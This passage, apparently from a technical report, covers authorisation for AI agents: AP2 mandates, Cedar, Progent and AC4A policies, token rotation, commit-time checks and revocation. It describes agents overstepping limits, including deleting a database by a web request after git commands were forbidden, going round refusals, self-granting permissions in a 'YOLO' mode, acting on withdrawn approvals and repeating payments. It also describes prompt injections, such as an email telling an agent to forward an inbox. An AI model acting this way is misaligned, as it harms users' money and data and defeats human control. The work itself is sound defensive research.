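Suppose the agent finds the shoes at $199, buys them, and then signs a second pair of closed mandates for another basket at the same shop. Every signature is valid and the price is below $200. Nothing in the open mandate records that the agent has already used it.

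AP2 forbids the agent from presenting a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. The documentation assigns this duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is the language model. That seems to be a mistake, since AP2 assumes that an attacker may control the model. A later passage suggests that ordinary code should check each closed mandate before signing it, which would be much safer.

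Outside the agent, this protection is optional, since credential providers, networks and payment processors "may" reject overlapping mandates. They must keep a record of payments when a user approves repeated purchases, because AP2 then allows a total budget and a maximum number of payments. The same record could stop a second use of a one-off mandate, so it is hard to see why AP2 leaves the choice to them.

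*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) points out that keeping a record is not enough if two requests arrive together, because both can be checked against the same balance and approved. In its design, the system reserves the money before issuing a credential for one exact transaction, and the payment step uses up that credential. The paper is by executives of ChainIT, which sells the system, and it describes the architecture without testing it. Still, the problem applies to any budget that several agents share, including the one for the trip to Paris.

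### Withdrawing a token that nobody has to look up

If Maria changes her mind at 14:03, the file service can delete its record of K, but that disables every macaroon derived from the key, including the planner's own. The file service receives no information about the sub-agent's token until someone uses it. The planner cannot cancel only that token unless it added a third-party caveat that requires a fresh check. Without one, it has to wait until the token expires at 14:10.

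Public keys make a token harder to revoke, because many services may accept it without consulting its issuer. Subramanian and Sengupta write that revocation is "extremely hard or even impossible" if the receiver checks the token entirely offline. They prefer that the service look up each token's status, despite the delay.

AP2 recommends that agents show users their active mandates and notify them of purchases, but it has no standard message for withdrawing a mandate, and none of its four errors is for a withdrawn mandate. The credential provider sees every Payment Mandate before releasing any money, so it could refuse the purchase if Maria had a way to tell it she had withdrawn the mandate. Under version 0.2, she has to rely on the agent's own app to stop using the mandate or wait for it to expire.

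## Policy languages for agent permissions: Cedar, Progent and AC4A

Macaroons and mandates contain their own limits. A company can also keep its rules in one place and check every tool call against them before the call runs. It writes the rules in a policy language, a formal notation for stating which requests are permitted, and an ordinary program evaluates them without using the model.

Suppose a shop's support agent may refund up to £50, but only on orders placed by the customer it is talking to. An OAuth scope such as `refunds.write` would permit a refund of any size on anybody's order. The shop could create a scope for small refunds and one for each customer's orders, but someone would still have to write the code that checks the amount and the owner. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that scopes limit what an application may do for a user but leave the actual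 decision to the service that holds the data.

### Why the rule belongs outside the prompt

Putting the rule in the agent's prompt would not guarantee that the agent follows it, because a malicious customer might talk the model out of it through prompt injection, or the model might make a mistake. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted part of the system. A model can act only through the program that runs its tools, so a check at that point can stop a call regardless of what the model has concluded. Crane drew the same lesson from the loss of PocketOS's database.

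AWS accepts that checks written into each tool are more robust than a prompt, but considers them hard to audit when spread across many tools. Like South, it worries that people who must approve every call will do so without thinking. Some products use a second model to approve actions instead, such as Claude Code's classifier, but that model can also be wrong.

### The refund rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language that AWS developed. Each policy permits or forbids something. It names a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource, and it can add conditions. The shop's rule might look like this, with amounts in pence:

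```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.amount <= 5000 &&
  resource.customer == context.customer
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Order
)
when { resource.finalSale };
```

The `context` holds facts about the request. The shop's software must fill in `context.customer` from the customer's login. If the model supplied it, a hijacked agent could name whichever customer owned the order it wanted to refund.

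AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the procedure for reaching a decision:

1. If any `forbid` policy matches the request, Cedar refuses it.
2. If no `forbid` policy matches and at least one `permit` policy does, Cedar allows it.
3. If nothing matches, Cedar refuses it.

Suppose a customer called Amir asks for a £30 refund on order 1187. The `permit` policy matches because the amount, 3000 pence, is below the limit and Amir is the order's customer. The `forbid` policy doesn't match because the order was not a final sale, so Cedar allows the refund.

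If the agent instead tries to refund £30 on order 1190, which somebody else placed, the second condition fails. No policy matches, so Cedar refuses by default. Order 1192 is Amir's but was a final sale, so both policies match. Cedar refuses a refund on that order too, because `forbid` overrides `permit`.

The order of the policies does not matter, so the shop's security team can add a ban without checking which permissions it might conflict with. Cedar has no loops, so evaluation always finishes. It also keeps no record of earlier requests, so identical requests get identical answers.

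According to Cedar's documentation, Cedar returns each decision with a list of the policies that determined it. For order 1192 the list contains the `forbid` policy, while for order 1190 it is empty. A host could use this to write a better error message. If the list is empty, nobody has granted the permission and it may be worth asking for, whereas a `forbid` policy means that somebody has already decided against it.

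### Cedar in Amazon's AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. In March 2026, AWS announced the full release of a policy layer for it (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The layer works at a gateway between the agent and its MCP tools. Each tool becomes a Cedar action, the caller's OAuth token identifies the principal, and the call's arguments go into the context. In AWS's sample code, a $750 refund should fail because the limit is $500.

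The gateway could enforce the shop's £50 limit, but it would have trouble checking whose order it is. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the resource in a policy is always the gateway, never an order, and policy authors cannot define new types of resource. A policy can compare a customer number in the call with one in the token, if the tool takes such an argument. It cannot look up who placed order 1190, so the refund tool has to check that itself.

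When an agent asks which tools exist, the gateway leaves out any that the policies always forbid. A hijacked agent then has fewer tools to misuse, but an honest agent may tell the user that the shop has no refund tool when a rule forbids its use. A web server creates the same ambiguity when it returns a 404 (not found) instead of a 403 (forbidden). A tool that the policies permit in some circumstances stays on the list, so the support agent would see the refund tool and might still try to refund £60.

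In AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, an agent whose call is refused receives a tool result marked as an error, with text explaining that the gateway denied the call because of a policy. The reason given in the example is "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)". The agent can tell that the call was refused, so it has no reason to retry as it would after a fault. However, the message doesn't identify the condition that failed, so an agent that asked for £60 can't tell whether £50 would have worked.

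The gateway checks only calls to MCP tools. It always allows MCP's prompts and resources, which are ready-made instructions and data that a server offers. It can't control requests that don't pass through it, so it would not have stopped the command-line request at PocketOS.

### Rego and OpenFGA

Companies also use policy systems that are more general than Cedar or organised differently. Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, can work through any structured data supplied to it, such as a full list of orders, and can return a detailed answer as well as a yes or no. Policy writers must add the default refusal themselves, and Rego's flexibility makes policies harder to analyse mathematically. OpenFGA, which follows the design of Google's Zanzibar system, stores relationships such as "Amir placed order 1187" and checks whether a chain of them connects the requester to the resource.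 This suits the ownership half of the shop's rule. Ibrahim and Li chose OpenFGA for agents because, unlike Zanzibar, it can also attach conditions to a relationship. Such a condition could enforce the £50 limit. They treat delegation as one more relationship, which lets a company add agents without rewriting its existing rules.

### Progent: rules that change during the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed a policy language specifically for agents' tool calls. A rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, and can state what should happen after a refusal. In Progent's notation, the shop's rule might be:

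```
allow refund when { amount <= 5000 and
                    order in ["1187", "1192"] }

forbid refund when { 5000 < amount },
  fallback request user inspection
```

Like Cedar, Progent gives `forbid` rules priority and blocks any call that no rule allows. The list of order numbers would come from looking up Amir's orders, which is possible because Progent's policies change as the agent works.

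In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes rules that allow the agent to read email and post to Slack. After the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name. One of the messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the agent's call to `send_email` because no rule allows it, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

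The injected text might also fool the model that writes the rules. Before a change takes effect, Progent therefore turns the old and new policies into logical formulas. An SMT solver, a program that finds out whether any values can satisfy a set of conditions, looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change is automatic only when

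```
A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)
```

Any other change needs approval, from a person or from a setting that the user has chosen. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement, because the agent's powers can only shrink between approvals. On one benchmark, only 6% of changes needed approval.

When Progent refuses a tool call, it can stop the agent, ask the user or return a message to the model. By default, it returns a message that gives the reason and tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments" and continue with the task. This is good advice if an injected email led the agent to make the call, since the user never wanted it. But if the call was part of the user's task, the message encourages the agent to look for a way round the rule. The agent's options are limited, because Progent by default refuses any tool that is not on the allowed list.

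Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data the agent reads. With GPT-4o used to run the agent and write the policies, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten scenarios, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their real tasks as they did without Progent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist these attacks better without help. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

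Progent can't prevent an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as a web page that leads a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. If the user installs Progent as a separate program between the agent and its MCP servers, it also doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools.

### AC4A: permissions over resources

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach permissions to resources instead of tools. Each application describes its resources as a tree. A calendar might be divided into years, months and days, so that a permission reads:

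```
Year(2026)::Month(June), read
```

When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application determines which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing is left over. If the call needs permissions for June and July and the user has granted only June, AC4A blocks the call because July is left over.

The same permissions apply when an agent uses a website through a browser. A configuration file links parts of the page to resources, and AC4A covers the forbidden parts with dark boxes before the agent sees the page. An agent with permission to read June's appointments can see them but not the button that saves a new one. Parts of the page that the file doesn't mention stay visible, so an omission exposes data, whereas Cedar denies any request that no policy permits.

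AC4A handles the shop's rule in the opposite way from AgentCore's gateway, because "this customer's orders" fits naturally as a branch of a resource tree and an amount does not. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a checkout limited to $200, which would have to be a separate resource from an ordinary checkout. They plan to add conditions on values later.

The AC4A evaluation consists of two case studies and includes no success rates. One is a game of noughts and crosses in which the agent must not read or delete the history of earlier games without permission. In the other, the agent books a flight using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June 2026, it could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user granted permission for that particular flight, and it then needed separate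 permission to read the credit card.

Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests on purpose, so their case studies show that the mechanism works with real websites but don't measure how often it would interfere with useful work or how often a developer would link a page to the wrong resource. In their view, the most serious practical limitation is having to write and maintain these links.

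### Four responses to a refusal

AC4A treats refusals as a normal part of a task, since an agent will often try something that the user has not yet allowed. The user chooses one of four modes:

| Mode | What happens after a refusal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for the missing permission | The user approves by reflex, or is away and the task waits |
| Skip | The agent suggests a way to avoid the resource, or asks how to proceed | The workaround has the effect that the user meant to prevent |
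| Infer | A model drafts the missing permission and the user confirms it | The draft is too broad, or injected text has influenced it |
| YOLO | A model drafts and grants the permission, and the agent retries until the call works | A refusal no longer stops anything |

Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the safest, provided the user writes the permissions by hand. They say YOLO ("you only live once") provides no security beyond keeping a log, and recommend it only for experiments or where an audit afterwards is enough.

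The modes are instructions in the agent's system prompt. In the first three modes, AC4A keeps blocking the call until the user grants permission, but whether the agent asks for permission or looks for a way around the block depends on the model. Sharma and Grossman did not measure this, though other researchers have tested what agents do after a refusal.

AC4A gives the user better information than AgentCore's error message does. Its dashboard shows which permissions the agent needed but didn't have, so a user whose agent failed to read the July calendar can grant access to July only. But permissions last until the user removes them. If the user lets an agent change one appointment on a certain day, the agent can later delete a different appointment on that day.

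### The same effect through another tool

A rule about one tool does not cover another tool that does the same thing. If a company forbids `send_email` to outside addresses, its agent could still disclose a document by posting it to a shared channel or putting the text in a calendar invitation. At PocketOS, the rules forbade destructive git commands, but the agent deleted the data with a web request.

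A list of every tool that can disclose a document would go out of date whenever somebody added a tool. A rule about the effect, such as "no customer data leaves the company", would last longer. AC4A comes closer to this kind of rule than Progent, whose rules each apply to one tool. In AC4A, permission to read June's data applies however the agent reaches that data.

Somebody still has to state what each tool does. AC4A relies on the application's own description of each call, so if a calendar call is described as reading January but also reads half of February, an agent with permission only for January will see those February entries too. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would list the data a tool can read, the people it can send data to and the changes it can make elsewhere. A contract blocks useful work if it lists too much and lets forbidden actions through if it leaves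 something out. It also has to change with the tool. A developer could make a document converter send files to an outside service without changing the tool's name or arguments.

A policy's limits can also be lost when the system issues a credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system issues a token that permits sending any mail. The mail service would accept the token as valid and also deliver the summary to Bob. Either the token must include the limits or something must enforce them before the request reaches the mail service.

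Checking an agent's call before it runs can't detect risks that depend on what the call returns. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give the example of an agent that may spend $20 on a cloud computer for reading data. The price, permission and receipt can all be in order, but the computer may come with an administrator's credential. The same call might have produced a harmless machine. Zhu and Wang propose quarantining whatever the provider returns until the system has established what it can do. Their reference implementation accepted all 20 safe test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They wrote the sequences themselves, so the result is better evidence that the design is consistent than that it would work with an unfamiliar provider.

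### Policies that a model writes from plain language

Because few people want to write Cedar by hand, AgentCore lets an administrator describe a rule in English, which a language model translates into a Cedar policy. Software then checks that the policy refers only to tools and arguments that exist. A program called Cedar Analysis also converts the policy into a formula and checks it for logical errors. If either check finds a problem, the model generates a new policy.

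Cedar Analysis can detect a policy that could never allow anything, such as one that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" when the author meant either. It can also detect a policy that allows everything, and a permission that a ban cancels out. When somebody edits a policy, it reports whether the new version allows more than the old one, much as Progent's solver does. In one of AWS's examples, an author adds a condition to an exception for limited-edition products. The new policy allows more than the old one, although it looks stricter, because the exception now applies to fewer orders. For example, it would allow an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy refused.

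None of this can detect a sensible policy that differs from what its author intended. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns about this and tells authors to read each policy beside the sentence it came from. Many errors are small, such as applying "no more than three transfers per hour" to each account when the author meant each customer. An introductory example in AWS's own documentation states that refunds are limited to "$500 or less", but the policy beneath it requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

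The translator should set aside rules that the language can't express. For example, it can't turn "no wire transfers at weekends" into a policy, because the language can't determine the day of the week. Nor can it translate an instruction to act in the customer's best interest, because that doesn't refer to a specific action.

AWS reports that its checks significantly improve the accuracy of translated policies, but gives no error rate. AC4A can also turn a sentence into a permission, and Sharma and Grossman give no error rate for that either. The closest thing to a measurement is Shi and colleagues' test of Progent under different approval settings on AgentDojo:

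| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Model writes one policy at the start and never changes it | 2.5% |
| Model updates the policy, and every expansion is approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Automatic refusal of every expansion allowed slightly fewer attacks than automatic approval. With other models writing the policies, the figure stayed below 5%.

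These percentages measure how many attacks succeeded, and a policy can be far too generous without any attack in the benchmark exploiting it. Even so, they show that a model can write fairly tight policies for everyday tasks, and that a person reviewing them still finds things to remove. The main result of 1.0% comes from the setting with automatic approval, where nobody acted on the solver's warnings, so the solver contributed little to it. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When they wrote rules by hand with that knowledge, no attack succeeded.

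### Limits on what several calls achieve together

The shop's Cedar policy allows an agent to refund £50 on Amir's order repeatedly, until it has paid out far more than he spent. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so each refund is within the limit.

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can take earlier calls into account. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a Dogwood policy can count calls, add up amounts or require an earlier step, such as a supervisor's approval of the same charge within the past 30 minutes. The shop could use it to cap Amir's refunds at £50 in total. It could probably also fix the ownership problem by allowing a refund only after a lookup in the same session has returned that order under Amir's name.

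Whoever writes the policy has to decide whether to add up completed or attempted transfers. InfoQ (2026) relays an example from AWS of the problem that Blackburn and colleagues found in shared budgets. Three transfers of $2,000 arrive together, and a policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three. Adding up attempted transfers prevents this, but it also includes failed attempts, so an agent that retries a refund after a network fault could use up Amir's whole allowance without paying him anything.

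Dogwood's record also covers only one session and at most the last 24 hours. The program that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier, and a new identifier resets the total to zero. AWS acknowledges that Dogwood therefore cannot enforce a limit such as ten transfers per customer per day across all the customer's sessions. Adding or editing a Dogwood rule also resets the total, because the gateway ends the open sessions and the agent has to start a new one with an empty history. If the shop tightened its refund policy at noon, the change might also reset every customer's refund allowance.

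Some permissions are acceptable alone but not in combination. Zhu and Wang consider a rule under which an agent may either read sensitive data or publish to the outside world, but not both. A check that looks at each permission separately will grant both. A Dogwood policy could forbid publishing after a sensitive read within one session. But if one agent reads the data and passes it to a second agent, which publishes it in its own session, neither session contains both steps. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and name limits on combined effects as one of the two main gaps in agent authorisation, along with enforcement while the agent is running.

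## Long tasks: expiring credentials, repeated actions and revocation

A policy check covers one call, but a long job can outlast the credentials and permissions it started with. Suppose at 09:00 Maria asks an agent to check 1,200 supplier invoices against her company's accounting records, correct any errors, and then pay a $500 bill she has approved. The job takes six hours, but the access token for the accounting service lasts one hour, and Maria will be in meetings for most of the day.

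### Renewing the token every hour

At 10:00 the token expires, and the agent's next attempt to save a correction fails with a 401. The host renews the token and repeats the call, which is safe because the service rejected the first attempt without changing anything. The host could avoid the error by renewing the token a few minutes early. It renews the token five times over six hours. The host only has to give the model the result of each call, and it doesn't have to show Maria anything.

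If renewal fails because the network is down or the authorization server is overloaded, the host should wait and try again. If the wait is long, the host can tell the model that the accounting service is temporarily unavailable, so the agent can work on something else. *Improved token refresh handling to address "Re-connecting" behavior (#6231)*, a change to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, separates temporary renewal failures from permanent ones. It also gives users different messages for expired, already used and revoked refresh tokens.

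### Two workers and one refresh token

By noon the host has split the job between two workers that share one stored login. The authorization server replaces the refresh token at every renewal, as MCP requires for clients that cannot keep a secret. This is called rotation, and it can go wrong as follows:

1. Both workers find that the access token has expired, and both read refresh token R1 from storage.
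2. Worker A sends R1 and receives a new access token and a new refresh token, R2.
3. Worker B sends R1, which is no longer valid.
4. The authorization server cannot tell whether B is a slow worker or a thief with a copy of R1, so it revokes R2.

Neither worker can now renew its access, and Maria has to log in again even though no token was stolen. The IETF's security guidance for OAuth accepts this inconvenience in order to stop real thieves. As an alternative to rotation, the guidance allows the server to tie a refresh token to a cryptographic key that the client holds.

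The host can prevent the race by letting one worker renew at a time:

```
take the lock
reread the stored login
if another worker has renewed it, use the new access token
otherwise renew, and save the new refresh token
release the lock
```

If this works, there is no need to notify the model or Maria. Codex had trouble with the same race. After a 401, it rereads its login file, checks that the file belongs to the same account, and uses the new tokens if another copy of Codex has saved some. Otherwise it renews the tokens itself. *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server (#11802)* closed two gaps in this procedure in response to continuing reports of the "already used" message.

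A lock on one machine can't stop a worker on another machine from using a copy of the same login. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)*, a guide to running Codex in automated builds, therefore tells users to keep a separate login file for each machine, or for each series of jobs that run one after another. It also warns against restoring an old copy of the file, because Codex may since have replaced the refresh token that the copy contains.

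The server can make the opposite mistake. *NEBULA* (2026), a specification for rotating refresh tokens, describes a server that processes both requests at once, finds R1 unused each time, and issues two valid successors. A thief could then keep renewing alongside the real client without the server detecting that R1 was reused. Under *NEBULA*, the server marks R1 as used only if it is still unused when it writes the change, so only one request can succeed. The server also accepts R1 again for a short grace period, in case the client never received the first reply. The period runs from the first renewal, so further attempts cannot extend it.

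### A login that only Maria can repair

At 13:30 Maria changes her password. Under the IETF's guidance, an authorization server may revoke refresh tokens after a password change. At 14:00 the host's renewal fails with `invalid_grant`, the OAuth error for a refresh token that is expired, revoked or otherwise invalid. Retrying will not help, so the host should save the work, ask Maria to log in again, and request only the scopes it had before.

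The host might send the model this message: "Access to the accounting service has ended, and Maria must log in again. Invoice 842 still has the old amount. Wait, and do not use other credentials." Maria should see a different message, such as "The agent needs you to log in to the accounting service again. It has checked 841 of 1,200 invoices and will continue from there."

A user's report on Apple's developer forum, *Claude integration in Xcode 26.4 results in 401 after some time*, describes an error that appeared in Apple's code editor after about a day. The message told the user to "obtain a new token or refresh your existing token", which only a program can do. Restarting the editor did not help, but logging out and back in did.

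| Event | What the host does | What the model is told | What Maria sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, access token expires | Renews it and repeats the call | Only the result of the call | Nothing |
| 12:00, two workers renew at once | Lets one renew and gives the other the new token | Nothing, if both recover | Nothing, if both recover |
| 14:00, refresh token refused | Stops retrying, saves the work and requests a login | Access has ended, one correction is unsaved, and it should wait | Which service needs a login, and how far the job has got |

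*Nexus* (2026) describes a system for running agents across computers and phones, and includes a small test of this kind of recovery. In each of 12 runs, an Android client had to open the phone's settings. In six runs, the server had replaced the client's credential. The client stopped when the server rejected the old credential, and did not continue until the researchers paired the phone again. It then completed the original command in all six runs. In the other six, it completed the command without interruption.

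The host could have warned Maria if her permission had been due to end at a fixed time. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) proposes that the authorization server tell the client when the refresh token and the user's authorisation will expire. The IETF's OAuth group has adopted the draft. With those dates, the host could have asked Maria at 09:00 to approve enough time for the whole job, but it would still have had no warning of the password change.

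### Why the agent should not hold the tokens

Token renewal follows fixed rules, so it does not need a language model. If a model handled tokens, they would be in its input, and an injected instruction could make it send them to an attacker. Refresh tokens are especially valuable to attackers because, as the IETF notes, they represent all the access the user has granted to a client.

A token vault is a service that stores credentials, renews them and attaches them to requests. The agent gets only a handle, an identifier such as `maria-accounting` that is useless to anyone outside the system. Anthropic offers vaults for the agents it hosts. According to *Managed Agents*, a guide for developers, the vault renews OAuth tokens automatically, and the tokens never enter the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs. Calls to MCP tools go through a proxy that finds the right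 token for the session. *Authenticate with vaults* adds that developers register each user's credentials once and refer to them by ID, which also helps them track which user an agent acted for.

Ordinary command-line programs look for a key on the machine. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes giving them a placeholder inside the sandbox instead. When a request leaves the sandbox for a domain the developer has approved, the vault system replaces the placeholder with the real key. If the developer changes the key during a six-hour job, the running session uses the new one.

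Anthropic chose this design over relying on narrow tokens alone, which would have meant guessing what Claude could not do with a limited token. But a hijacked agent can still use its handle to ask the proxy for any call the token permits, so the proxy also needs policy checks. A vault would have protected PocketOS only if Crane had also moved his forgotten domain token into it.

### Approval on another device

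At 14:00 Maria is in a meeting, away from the computer where the host would normally open a login page. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard, lets her approve on her phone instead:

1. The host contacts the authorization server directly, identifies Maria, and lists the scopes it needs. It can include a short message for her to read.
2. The authorization server returns a request number and its expiry time, and sends a prompt to Maria's phone.
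3. The host checks back at intervals, or waits for a notification. Until Maria answers, the server replies `authorization_pending`.
4. If she approves, the host receives new tokens. If she declines, it receives `access_denied`, and if she doesn't answer in time, `expired_token`.

After `access_denied`, the host should end the job or ask Maria what she wants, but after `expired_token` it can ask again later. Because Maria did not start the login herself, she needs a way to recognise the request. A message such as "Continue checking invoices, job 17" helps if she saw the same job number that morning.

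Otsuka and colleagues object that people using CIBA cannot approve actions as fast as autonomous agents take them. This is a good argument against sending Maria a prompt for every correction, but a much weaker one against sending her a single prompt during a six-hour job.

The host should save the work before it sends that prompt. Maria may not answer until evening, and by then the host may have shut down the agent's machine. The saved record should include the corrections already made, the one that failed, the approvals the agent is relying on, and the reference numbers of any payments in progress. Without these, a restarted agent might recheck 841 invoices or send a payment twice. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, which lets the host reconstruct a run after its container has disappeared. The record shouldn't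 contain refresh tokens, since rotation would soon make them useless to the host.

When Maria logs in, the host should check that the account and scopes are the same as before the pause. The agent should then reread invoice 842, because a colleague may have changed it in the meantime.

### When permission ends before the action

Near the end of the job, the agent reads Maria's approval of the $500 bill and prepares the payment. Maria then learns that the goods were faulty and withdraws her approval. The token is still valid and the bill has not changed, so the bank pays.

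Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorisation, which means checking the approval at the moment a change becomes permanent. The service makes the change only if:

- the approval is still in force;
- the facts behind it, such as the version of the bill, are current;
- any necessary earlier steps are complete;
- the request matches the approved action exactly;
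- nobody has cancelled the part of the job that is making the request.

A single approval must satisfy all of these. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves on to version 8. Somebody issues approval 4 for that version and later revokes it, while approval 3 stays in force. A program that looked separately for a live approval and for a current version would find both, although no live approval covers version 8. In logical notation:

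```
correct:  ∃ approval  ∀ condition:  the approval meets the condition
wrong:    ∀ condition ∃ approval:   the approval meets the condition
```

The check and the change must also happen as one indivisible step, or Maria could withdraw her approval between them. If different services hold the approval and the money, the approval service issues a reservation for that exact payment, which works once and expires quickly. The bank uses up the reservation as it pays. A small gap remains, because the reservation stays usable until it expires, even if Maria withdraws her approval. Santos-Grueiro's tests used reservations lasting from 10 milliseconds to 10 seconds.

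Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice a withdrawn approval by themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks while somebody changed an approval or a fact it depended on. Their instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many runs ended in an unauthorised change when the service did not check:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
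|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests as possible hacking. The first column includes some changes that the models had no way to detect, so it is not an entirely fair test. When their ordinary reading tools could have revealed the change, each model still went ahead in more than half of the cases. A status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet checked it in only 12. A host that learns of a withdrawal should therefore tell the model rather than rely on it to check.

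A notice can still arrive too late. Qwen made 15 unauthorised changes after a notice, 12 of them because it had sent the write together with the preparatory step. Systems that pause a job for approval have a similar weakness. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, shows the user the state of a record when the agent requests a change, accepts the approval later, and then runs the change without rechecking the record. In one test, all 28 writes affected by an intervening change went through without valid approval. With Santos-Grueiro's check added, the service refused all 28.

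The check can also refuse harmless work. If an approval applies to a whole record, it goes out of date when someone edits a field the agent never used. The bank or accounting service also has to cooperate, and somebody has to list every fact an approval depends on. In the tests, the check added an average of less than a millisecond of processing per action.

### One approval, two payments

Suppose instead that Maria's approval stands. The agent pays the $500 with a single-use token, but the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives. A 401 would have shown that the payment had not gone through, but without a reply the host can't tell whether it did, so the agent requests the payment again. The authorization server finds a valid approval and issues a new single-use token. The bank then pays another $500, even though each token was used only once.

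Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this semantic replay. Their system, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the approval itself, identified by the user, the action with all its details, and the moment the user confirmed it. The record also holds the number of times the action may happen, which for Maria's bill is one. It passes through three states:

1. **Issued.** The approval is ready to use. Another request for the same payment returns this record and does not create a new one.
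2. **Prepared.** One worker has claimed the payment. CapLease assigns it an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every retry.
3. **Committed.** The bank has returned a receipt with that key.

If the host crashes in the second state, it doesn't know whether the bank has paid. It sends the request again with the same key, and a bank that supports such keys returns the original receipt without paying twice. For an approval with a limit of *b* uses, CapLease is meant to guarantee that

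```
payments made ≤ payments started ≤ uses issued ≤ b
```

The first inequality depends on the bank. If it ignores the key, a retry can still pay twice.

Xu and colleagues tested three families of models in 10,152 runs in which the outcome of an important action was uncertain. The agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of the runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. The situations were designed to be confusing, so these rates don't show how often agents make duplicate payments in ordinary use.

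Systems that recorded only previously seen tokens issued a new token for every repeated request. Progent, which uses rules to decide whether an action is permitted, did not stop the duplicates either. CapLease stopped all of them, and so did an ordinary server database with the same records. The protection therefore comes from recording the approval, which a developer could do without adopting a new kind of token.

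CapLease also has to recognise the same payment when the agent words it differently. Rules written for each tool reduced missed matches from 13.9% to 0.9% in a test with 324 equivalent pairs. It also depends on someone describing the tools correctly. When Xu and colleagues labelled tools that make changes as read-only, 97% of their security tests ended in an unsafe action.

Agents finished more tasks safely when a refusal included an explanation. Of 100 tasks under attack, they safely finished nine with a bare refusal, 37 with a structured explanation, and 55 with help to replan from the stated reason. For a repeated payment, the host could tell the model that the bank has already paid the bill and give the receipt number. Maria should see only one payment. If the host can't yet confirm whether the bank paid, it should tell her that instead of reporting a failure.

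### Stopping work that is already running

Suppose Maria now discovers that the agent has been using the wrong exchange rate and presses "Disconnect". The authorization server revokes the agent's token. But the agent has already scheduled payment reminders for 18:00, given a second agent its own token, and reserved money for a transfer. These may no longer depend on the original token.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of success are not enough. A task service that confirms a cancellation may only have agreed to try, which is all that MCP's task rules require. A program can exit after handing its work to another machine, and revoking one token may leave tokens derived from it untouched. Zhu and Wang propose a stronger goal, root-scoped quiescence. It means that nothing started under one particular permission can cause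 any further protected change. They reach it in three stages:

1. **Cut.** A central record marks Maria's permission as ended, so nobody can create new tokens or tasks under it.
2. **Fence.** Each service that can make changes installs a barrier and rejects later requests that rely on the old permission.
3. **Account.** Each service reports what it accepted before its barrier. The system also matches every message sent between services with its receipt or rejection, because a job in transit might otherwise appear on nobody's list.

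The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If a service doesn't answer, the result is indeterminate, however long the system waits. Maria's screen could show: "Stopped at the bank and the accounting service. The mail service has not confirmed, so reminders may still go out at 18:00." This is more useful than a green tick because it shows her where to intervene.

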